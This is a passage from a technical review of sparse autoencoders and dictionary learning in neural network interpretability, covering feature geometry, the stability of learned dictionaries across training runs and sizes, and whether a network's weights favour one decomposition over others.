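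Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many features can be active before such mistakes occur. Their readout takes an inner product with each feature's own direction, then applies a threshold and a ReLU to identify which features are on. Each feature is either on or off. For p features in n dimensions, if features switch on at random and their directions form a nearly tight frame with low coherence, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about n/log p active features. The limit falls to about √n if the readout must succeed for every combination. For equiangular tight frames, they find the exact worst-case limit. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, the readout is correct for every combination of three but fails for some combinations of four. It also succeeds on a combination of six, so the worst case is a poor guide to the typical one.

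Solving for the sparsest code can recover concepts from fewer dimensions than linear readout needs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, for a million concepts with 100 active at once, sparse recovery would need about 920 dimensions, while linear readout with a small error would need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. Both estimates set unknown constants in the formulas to one, so only the contrast between them is reliable.

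### Is efficient geometry a sign of design?

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tests whether a near-optimal arrangement of features in a trained network is something that training discovered, as the effort engineers put into constructing equiangular tight frames might suggest. For each feature, the paper takes the best linear read direction that gives 1 for the feature itself and measures the average squared response to all the others. The minimum possible value of this average depends only on p and n.

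Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum average interference. Borobia et al. explain this with leverage, the share of the n dimensions that each feature has to itself after the best readout discounts the others. Average interference is at its minimum exactly when all the shares are equal, and in large random sets they are nearly equal. Low average interference is therefore not evidence of design. Low interference between the worst pair of directions would be better evidence, since random directions do not attain the Welch bound on it.

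Trained dictionaries were further from the minimum than random ones. The team measured 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE dictionaries, and all exceeded the minimum by between 0.6% and 20%. They then trained SAEs in the same way on a trained model and on a randomly initialised copy of it. In all ten pairs of layers, the SAE for the random copy was within 0.7% of the minimum. They conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned. This seems right, but the matrices are mostly SAE dictionaries, and the network's own feature directions, if it has any, may be arranged differently. An SAE may also treat structured activations differently from random ones.

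The arrangement also depends on the training objective. Borobia's team trained small networks and found that penalising the fourth power of the error kept interference at the minimum, while penalising the square raised it to 18 to 32 times the minimum. Shi and colleagues report that correlated features can form clusters and cycles in toy networks, which would be one reason a learned dictionary might divide its space unevenly.

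### What each architecture assumes

Wavelets can represent signals that are smooth between occasional jumps with few coefficients, but they need many for steady tones. An engineer who chooses wavelets therefore assumes the signals will be of the first kind. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing an SAE architecture similarly involves an assumption about the shape of concepts.

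The encoder's nonlinearity can be described as a projection: it replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list of an allowed kind. ReLU allows any list without negative entries, so (2, 1, −1) becomes (2, 1, 0). TopK also limits the number of non-zero entries to k, so with k = 1 the same list becomes (2, 0, 0). The allowed set determines the region of activation space in which a latent can be active. For a ReLU latent, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold, has the same limitation. TopK regions are wedges, which suit concepts that differ in angle, but using a fixed k amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

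Hindupur's team built datasets to violate each assumption. In one test, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane, and no straight line could separate some clusters near the origin from the rest. The team scored how well single latents matched each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a separable cluster and at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each. A TopK SAE reduced the error on a concept below 20% only when k exceeded that concept's dimension.

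They then designed an SAE for such data, SpaDE, which measures the distance from the activation vector to a set of learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. It scored 1 on both clusters, and its best latents also matched image classes most closely in tests on a vision model. But SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that concepts are separated by distance, and its designers do not present it as the best SAE for every purpose. In a companion essay, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they warn against ranking SAEs only by how sparsely and accurately they rebuild activations, since two with similar scores may find different concepts.

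### A tool or an estimate

People can treat a learned dictionary as a tool, which they choose because it does a job well, or as an estimate of units that the network already has. Signal processing researchers mostly treat it as a tool. Olshausen and colleagues write that the best dictionary depends on the statistics of images "as well as task demands", and they do not ask whether photographs are really made of ridges and blobs. The tests of detection and clean editing that Vafaii's team use can also be seen as tests of a tool, because more than one dictionary could pass them.

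Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat the dictionary as an estimate. Saying that atoms point in the wrong directions assumes that right directions exist. Their synthetic data has right directions because they planted them. On real language models, they had to test usefulness instead. Classical dictionary learning classified text with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a simple classifier on the raw activations.

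Hindupur's team is harder to classify. They want SAEs designed for particular tasks and doubt that any one design is best everywhere, which sounds like the engineer's view. But their reason is that an SAE's assumptions must match the true structure of the activations, which implies that there is a structure to estimate.

Bricken's team also combine the two. They say that a decomposition is useful for interpretation if it meets three conditions:

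- People can describe the inputs that activate each feature.
- People can describe what changing a feature does to later layers, and the description agrees with the first one.
- The features account for a large part of what the layer does.

These are conditions for a dictionary to be useful, and several different dictionaries could meet them. The worry that an encoder is "too strong" reflects the other attitude, since someone who only wanted a good tool would have no reason to reject a stronger encoder.

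Shi and colleagues distinguish three claims about a feature: that one can read its value from the activations, that one has found its direction, and that the network uses it. An SAE used for monitoring may need evidence only for the first, but one taken as an estimate of the network's own units needs evidence for all three. That estimate is doubtful if equally good SAEs trained on the same activations learn different directions.

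## Do sparse autoencoders find one dictionary or many?

If a network builds its activations from one set of features, two SAEs trained the same way should both find that set, though their latents may be in a different order. Researchers have tested this by changing the random starting weights, the number of latents and the training data. Most early evidence pointed to many dictionaries, but a theory from October 2026 supports a single dictionary.

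### Changing the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each SAE in their main pair had 32,768 latents and was trained on the activations of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, over 8 billion tokens.

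Comparing two dictionaries requires first pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1). They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder atoms. A feature counted as shared if both runs paired the same two latents, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this test. Another pair, with about 131,000 latents each and trained on a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

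Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another SAE, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. Overlap fell when they used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more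 with one another than TopK SAEs did.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2 and searched for the atoms of one SAE in the other 95. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few atoms were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

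Removing the unstable atoms damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But as a group, the unstable atoms spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity. It resembles the case of a click and a steady level that always occur together, where the data determine a plane but not two directions within it. However, the shared subspaces have an effective dimension around 60% of that of the whole space, and any two subspaces that large must overlap to some extent.

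### Changing the size

The best-known effect of training a larger SAE is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Bricken's team found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. If larger SAEs only split latents this way, a small dictionary would be a coarse version of a large one.

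In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs do not learn a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

The first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the latent has added missing information. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had and should replace an old latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method uses cosine similarity as a guide. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller SAE had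 a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched latents cut the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%, so small dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarse.

The second method is to train another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE, using about four latents per atom. It broke an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

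The large dictionary thus contained mixtures of atoms from a smaller one. If larger SAEs kept finding more basic units, we would expect the reverse. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the Einstein atom may also have a component specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse combinations whether or not the network makes any.

Leask and colleagues explain the mixtures with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary with six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, needs one. If blue and square are orthogonal atoms of length 1, each with weight 1, their absolute weights add up to 2. A single "blue square" atom of length 1 needs a weight of √2, or about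 1.41. An SAE with room for nine atoms can therefore lower its penalty by replacing the six simpler atoms with the nine combinations.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows how general this effect is. Under a penalty on absolute weights, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only while another is on. It could not contain both "base64" and "digits in base64", even if the network represented both. Feature splitting is therefore a consequence of the objective, not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

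Dorrell also studies dictionaries far wider than any in use, and finds that the optimum gives every ray of data (every direction from the origin in which data points lie) its own atom. This is to be expected because atoms have length 1, so the weights in an exact code can't add up to less than the vector's length. A single atom pointing along the vector reaches this minimum. For s = (5, 1, 1, 1), the length is √28 (about 5.29), while the weights in 4e1 + 2w1 add up to 6. If s is common in the data and there is an atom to spare, giving s its own atom lowers the penalty compared with coding it as a separate click and level.

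Leask and colleagues advise training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they tested how well a single latent could detect known properties of text, the best size depended on the dataset. Choosing a size this way is normal engineering, but it offers little support for treating the latents as the network's own units.

### High scores for random directions

Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and perform on benchmarks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ask in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether good scores show that an SAE has found the right features.

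They first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them with random positive weights. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. In the more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6% of the data points and others in only three per million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but while TopK recovered 43% of the true features, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

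The SAE types differed even more when all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. So the architecture can determine whether an SAE finds the right dictionary, even when one exists and the settings are correct. The reconstruction score is little help in detecting failure. The classical uniqueness theorems don't help much here either, since they assume exact or nearly exact reconstruction.

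Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version kept the decoder atoms fixed and another kept the encoder vectors fixed. A third let the atoms move, but only while their cosine with their starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on all four measures:

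| Measure | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because an atom can stay within the limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction. For example, it can be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a useful direction orthogonal to that start. If two SAEs with different seeds each learned such an atom for the same feature, the two atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.36. The usual test would count the feature as missing from both runs, although both SAEs respond to it. Trained SAEs may therefore still learn something, but the experiment shows that these benchmarks can't distinguish a correct dictionary from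 a very rough one, so they can't settle whether a correct one exists.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if every training run found the same atoms, the runs might encode the same input differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore requires that independent training runs of a stable SAE produce nearly the same dictionary and give each input nearly the same code, up to the order and sign of the latents.

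They prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary don't necessarily activate the same latents. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, another encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. In the merged dictionary of spikes and square waves, for example, the signal (1, 1, 0, 0) equals both e1 + e2 and w1 + w2. Two SAEs with these same eight atoms could therefore describe it with entirely different latents, and comparing only their atoms would not reveal the difference.

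The restricted isometry property would rule out such ties, but for a large learned dictionary it is impossible to check and probably false. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition, the approximate restricted isometry property. For any two inputs in the data, they take the latents active on either input and require that the energies of code and signal agree to within a fraction δ for every code that uses only those latents. This ignores combinations of atoms that never arise. In the merged dictionary, e1, e2, w1 and w2 are linearly dependent, so δ is at least 1 for any set that contains all four. But if the data only combine e1 with one square wave at a time, no two inputs involve more than e1 and two waves, and δ is about 0.71.

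The main theorem says that two SAEs that satisfy this condition, and reconstruct the data accurately, must have similar dictionaries and similar codes. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also requires varied data, in which no two atoms always occur together and each atom is sometimes the only one that two inputs share. (The example with e1 in every input would fail this requirement.)

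Nelson's team then made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. AbsTopK allows negative weights, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. iSAE adds a penalty for violating the isometry condition, and iSAE-ME replaces the usual encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. They measured the overlap between two codes as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either.

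| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (a vision model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the full set of changes made the codes almost perfectly stable. Part of the improvement arose because the data's true weights could be negative, which favours the three modified designs. On Pythia-160M, where each code had 40 active latents, two TopK runs shared about 23 of them (an overlap of 0.398). Allowing negative weights raised this to about 31. Adding the isometry penalty lowered it again, although the penalty did help when orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes instead of the SAE's encoder. The five-step encoder reconstructed Pythia's activations best but was the least stable of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining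 problem lies in training rather than in what the encoder can express. Real activations may also violate the theorem's assumptions, which the artificial ones were designed to satisfy.

### The case for one dictionary

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) examine what a postulate about representations would imply about SAEs. Under the postulate, as under the superposition hypothesis, every representation is a weighted sum of feature directions. The postulate is more exact, because it also requires that the weights are never negative, that at most K of them are non-zero for any input, and that no combination of 2K or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic and K the description length of the dictionary.

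Hillar and Sommer's theorem shows that sufficiently varied data determine a dictionary among all those with the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues widen the competition. They call a rival dictionary efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has the same size and the same description length as the atomic dictionary.
- It has a smaller description length, whatever its size.
- It has fewer atoms and less than twice the description length.

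Their first theorem states that, for sufficiently rich data, the only efficient dictionary that represents every input exactly is the atomic one, up to the order of its atoms. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until a tree appears on its own, when the speaker needs a second word to subtract the sidewalk.

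The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, where nine atoms describe every input with one latent instead of two, because that data isn't "rich" in the theorem's sense. Blue and square always have the same strengths there, so all blue squares lie on one ray and a single atom covers them. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane. An atom for equal amounts of each can't on its own represent an input with twice as much square as blue, and no finite number of such atoms could cover every ratio. The theorem would then rule out the nine-atom dictionary. Real activations may fall somewhere in between, with strengths that vary a little, and an SAE that tolerates some error can still lower its penalty by using atoms for mixtures.

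Richness also requires every set of K atoms to occur together in some input. With 131,072 atoms and K = 128, there are more than 10^439 such sets, and many would combine incompatible properties, such as being a one-word text and being a long text.

The second theorem, the recovery principle, assumes less about the data and applies to dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Under this theorem, a dictionary of m atoms, trained with the right K to within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, recovers the most common features. A feature is guaranteed to be recovered if the share of inputs containing it exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only as √m, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed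 to recover only about ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean, so the open question is whether the postulate describes real models.

They tested it on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

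If the recovery principle holds, features in a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger sizes, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Among the larger SAEs, features that were active on more texts were more likely to reappear, as the theory predicts.

SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues split their data either at random or by whether a dataset drew on Wikipedia, and compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on the separate parts. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched. Shared data alone doesn't explain this, because principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most, matched at most 15% of directions on the same comparisons and usually about 1%.

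### Feature splitting as a passing stage

The theory's most surprising prediction is that a broad feature lost through splitting should come back in a still larger SAE. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", which are learned atoms that mix several true ones. Take a true feature for pets and two narrower ones for dogs and cats:

- With one latent to spend on this family, the SAE learns mostly "pet", with a little dog and cat mixed in. It is active for every pet.
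- With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". No latent is active for all pets, so "pet" seems to have split.
- With three latents, it can learn all three features separately, and "pet" returns.

They found this sequence in Gemini SAEs by embedding single words and looking for latents that respond to the first letters. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words that activate a latent.

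| SAE size | Latent | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a", with traces of the others | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" mixed with "ah" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" mixed with "a" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest and largest SAEs each have a single latent that detects words starting with "a", but the middle-sized SAE does not. On average, single latents in the two largest SAEs were the best detectors at every level of the hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species.

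The percentages are better evidence than the descriptions of the latents. To describe a mixture, Peng and colleagues treat the atoms of the 131,072-latent SAE as the true ones, so the largest SAE looks pure by definition. They present this account as a sketch that needs systematic tests. They also found that the loss of "a" disappears when the smaller SAEs can use 128 active latents. Splitting may therefore depend more on how few atoms each input can use than on the total number of atoms.

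### How far do the results conflict?

The studies report very different levels of agreement between seeds, but they define agreement differently. Paulo and Belrose require a match in both the encoder and the decoder, while the others compare only the decoder atoms.

| Activations | SAE type | Latents | Vectors compared | Shared across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | TopK | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
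| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | TopK | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | TopK | 16,384 | decoder | about 75% |
| GPT-2 (Leask and colleagues) | ReLU | several sizes | decoder | 94% |
| Gemini embeddings (Peng and colleagues) | TopK | 512 | decoder | 92% |
| Gemini embeddings (Peng and colleagues) | TopK | 4,096 | decoder | 87% |
| Gemini embeddings (Peng and colleagues) | TopK | 32,768 | decoder | 55% |

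The highest agreement between two SAEs of the same size comes from Leask and colleagues, who argue against canonical units, while Peng and colleagues, who argue for one dictionary, found only 55% agreement at their largest tested size. Results from both groups fit a pattern in which percentage agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose interpret this as divergence with scale, but the number of shared atoms in the Gemini SAEs rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. The recovery principle would lead us to expect a growing core of common features and an unstable remainder that grows even faster. This pattern would also be consistent with frequent features being well defined and rare ones having no preferred directions at all.

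The threshold matters too. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so about half of one atom's squared length can be orthogonal to its match. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would almost never be this close, but 0.7 is still a loose standard for calling two directions the same. It can also be too strict. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors with one trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million vectors from Gemma-2-2B, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, yet only 2.2% passed the 0.7 test. With 50 million vectors, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%.

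Matching latents between runs is a weak standard by itself, because matched latents can respond to different things. In one matched pair from a ReLU SAE, the smaller run's latent responded to the word "average" and its partner to mathematical formatting. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both latents have the same index number, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, part of the agreement comes from those shared weights. Their clearest result is that reconstruction nearly stops improving long before the atoms stop changing, so some of the reported instability may be due to too little training.

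Sparsity settings probably explain more of the conflict over size. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew from 768 to 98,304. Combining several features into one atom is then a good use of the extra capacity, so the Einstein atom becomes a mixture. Peng and colleagues let the number of active latents grow with the dictionary, and their theorem assumes the correct K. When they raised the number of active latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE from 32 to 128, the share of its atoms that survived in every larger size fell from 72.6% to 58.7%.

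However, the runs they list don't include a 131,072-latent SAE with few active latents, which would show directly whether strict sparsity turns stable atoms back into mixtures. Increasing the number of active latents doesn't always help, since it reduced agreement between seeds on Pythia. And if a dictionary emerges only at the correct K, researchers need a way to find K other than choosing the value that gives the most stable result.

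It is harder to judge how much these results depend on using embedding models. At 32,768 latents, the Gemini SAEs agreed across seeds only somewhat more than the Pythia SAEs did, even though their test was easier to pass. The Gemini dictionary was also less overcomplete, with about 11 atoms per dimension compared with Pythia's 43. On these figures, embeddings don't look dramatically more stable than the inner layers of a language model. But nobody has yet run the tests of survival across sizes on inner layers, and Peng and colleagues name this as a natural next step.

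### Would agreement show that the network uses the dictionary?

If better training made SAEs agree completely across seeds, sizes and datasets, we would know that the activations and the training objective together determine a dictionary, but not that later layers read the activations along its atoms. PCA gives the same directions on every run over the same data (unless two directions have equal variance), yet few researchers would conclude that a network computes with principal components. Sparse coding also finds striped patches in photographs, which do not compute anything. SAEs with the same objective can also share its distortions. If an atom for blue squares lowers the penalty, every run may learn one, even in a network that handles colour and shape separately.

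Agreement between different networks is open to a similar doubt. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 features whose activity matched closely between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. They suggest that different models may share one set of atomic features. But the shared texts could also explain the match, since both models embedded the same ones and mechanical bearings are a distinct topic in them regardless of the model. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights produced latents with plausible descriptions.

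Disagreement between SAEs is also inconclusive. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial activations from a known dictionary, and three of the four types of SAE missed more than 90% of it. SAEs could therefore disagree on real activations even if those activations had a true dictionary.

Embeddings are a poor place to look for evidence that particular atoms are used. A search system usually compares two embeddings by their inner product, which stays the same if we rotate all the embeddings together. The comparison therefore favours no direction over another, and any preference for particular atoms has to come from how the embeddings are distributed. An activation vector inside a network, by contrast, passes to layers with fixed weights, which respond to some directions and not to others.

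## Can a network's computation favour one decomposition?

Researchers can find the read directions of a network's later layers in its weight matrices. If those directions fit one set of atoms much better than others, researchers have a reason to prefer that set, regardless of its sparsity or their intended use for it.

### Counting connections

Suppose a later layer takes the inner product of an activation vector x with a read direction r. If x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, the result is

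⟨r, x⟩ = c₁⟨r, d₁⟩ + c₂⟨r, d₂⟩ + …

The left side doesn't depend on the atoms, so every exact expansion of x gives the same output, and we can't tell which expansion to prefer by observing what the network does. The numbers ⟨r, dᵢ⟩ on the right do depend on the atoms. If ⟨r, dᵢ⟩ is not zero, we can say that the reader has a connection to atom i.

The signal x = (1, 1, 0, 0) has two equally sparse codes in the merged dictionary, e1 + e2 in spikes and w1 + w2 in square waves. A reader along e1 favours the spike code because it has only one connection there, compared with two in the square-wave code. In the spike code it has a connection of 1 to e1 and none to e2, so its output is 1 + 0. In the square-wave code it has a connection of ½ to each wave, so its output is ½ + ½. A reader along w1 would favour the square-wave code for the same reason, and a reader along x would favour neither, since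 it has two connections in both.

Hundreds or thousands of later components in a network take one layer's activations as input. Some set of atoms might describe all of these components with far fewer connections than any other set, which would be a reason to favour that decomposition.

However, a low count can be easy to get. If a layer has no more readers than x has dimensions, and the readers are linearly independent, some basis always gives each reader exactly one connection. For example, the readers (1, −1) and (0, √2) have one connection each to the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, because the two pairs are dual bases. This also works for readers chosen at random. The count is more informative when readers outnumber dimensions. A basis of 128 atoms can give a single connection to readers in at most 128 different directions, so if 512 neurons all have few connections in some basis, their weights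 must have some structure.

### What a threshold adds

If a network were linear throughout, even its read directions would be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose one layer extracts x₁ and x₂ and the next layer combines them. We could make the first layer extract x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead, and adjust the next layer to undo the mixing. The network would then compute the same function with different read directions.

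A ReLU between the layers prevents this. Take the inputs (0, 0) and (−1, 1). With the original readers, the ReLU outputs are (0, 0) and (0, 1). With the mixed readers, both sums are 0 and the differences are 0 and −2, so the ReLU outputs are (0, 0) for both inputs and no later layer can distinguish them.

A threshold also makes extra connections harder to describe. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(⟨e1, x⟩ − ¾), which is ¼ for x = (1, 1, 0, 0). In the spike description, the output depends only on the coefficient of e1. In the square-wave description, the neuron receives ½ from w1 and ½ from w2, and either one alone would leave the output at zero, so we have to describe their effects together. A linear neuron would get ½ from each wave regardless of the other, and we could list the two effects separately.

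### Rotating the activations

One objection is that a network's coordinates are often arbitrary. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Suppose we apply the same rotation Q to every residual vector x and to all the weights that write to the stream or read from it. The network still computes the same function, because ⟨Qr, Qx⟩ = ⟨r, x⟩ for any direction r that a layer reads. The stream's coordinate axes are therefore arbitrary, but some directions may still be special because of how the weights use them.

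But the features rotate too. Suppose a network stores "this text is in French" along (1, 0) and a later layer reads it along the same direction. After a 45-degree rotation, both directions become (1, 1)/√2. The connection between them is still 1, and every other connection also stays the same. The argument shows that the first coordinate of the stream has no special meaning, but it doesn't show that every set of directions is an equally good fit for the components that read the stream.

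Stretching the activations is more of a problem for sparse autoencoders. We can double one coordinate and halve all the weights that multiply it, again without changing the function or any connection. An SAE's squared error then counts errors in that coordinate four times as heavily, so a different dictionary may have the lowest loss. Connections are therefore more closely tied to the network's function than an SAE's loss is. Many transformers, however, rescale each vector by its length before applying the weights, which rules out most stretches but no rotations.

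The symmetry breaks inside a layer because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71). The only changes of coordinates that give the same result before or after ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers. This makes the neuron axes special, unlike the axes of the residual stream. A feature may still involve many neurons, however, because the next layer may use a combination of them.

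### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticises methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation, such as SAEs and PCA. These methods look for features of the activations, which explain the statistics of the vectors, for example by describing them in as few bits as possible. Apollo's researchers want features of the model, which its own computations use. They suggest looking for the decomposition that gives the whole network the simplest causal graph, with features as nodes and as few edges as possible. This extends the connection count from one reader to all the layers.

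Several invented cases show how the structure in a network's activations can differ from the structure its computation uses. In the first, a network computes some function of two numbers. All the data lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An SAE trained on its activations may find atoms for different parts of the curve, although no computation in the network depends on the curve. Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use, and many of them still show up in its activations.

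A network may also use a curve but divide it differently from an SAE. An SAE might cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 atoms, each for a tiny segment, while the network uses 100 directions that are coarser in most places and finer where precision matters. SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer do divide the curve that encodes each word's position in the text into segments.

Another case is a smaller version of the coloured shapes, with two colours and two shapes, in which later layers have a separate reader for each colour and each shape. SAE training still favours one atom for each combination, but the four readers need fewer connections if each colour and each shape has its own atom. Each reader then connects to one atom, which makes four connections in total. With combination atoms, each reader connects to two, as the blue reader does to blue squares and blue circles, which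 makes eight. Combination atoms would need fewer connections if the next layer instead had a separate neuron for each combination, since each neuron's output would then follow a single atom. The activations are the same in both networks, so training an SAE on them can't determine which dictionary the network uses.

In the last case, ten neurons work together to compute x². Three are enough to show the idea, because

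ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2)

equals x² when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3:

| x | Neuron activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 9 |

The next layer's output depends only on the activations' component along (1, 2, 2). Changing the activations from (3, 2, 1) to (5, 1, 1), for example, leaves the output at 9. But the activations alone do not identify this direction. PCA on these four vectors finds a leading direction of about (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which accounts for 95% of the variance. That direction is 36 degrees from (1, 2, 2) and gives the most weight to the first neuron, which the next layer weights least.

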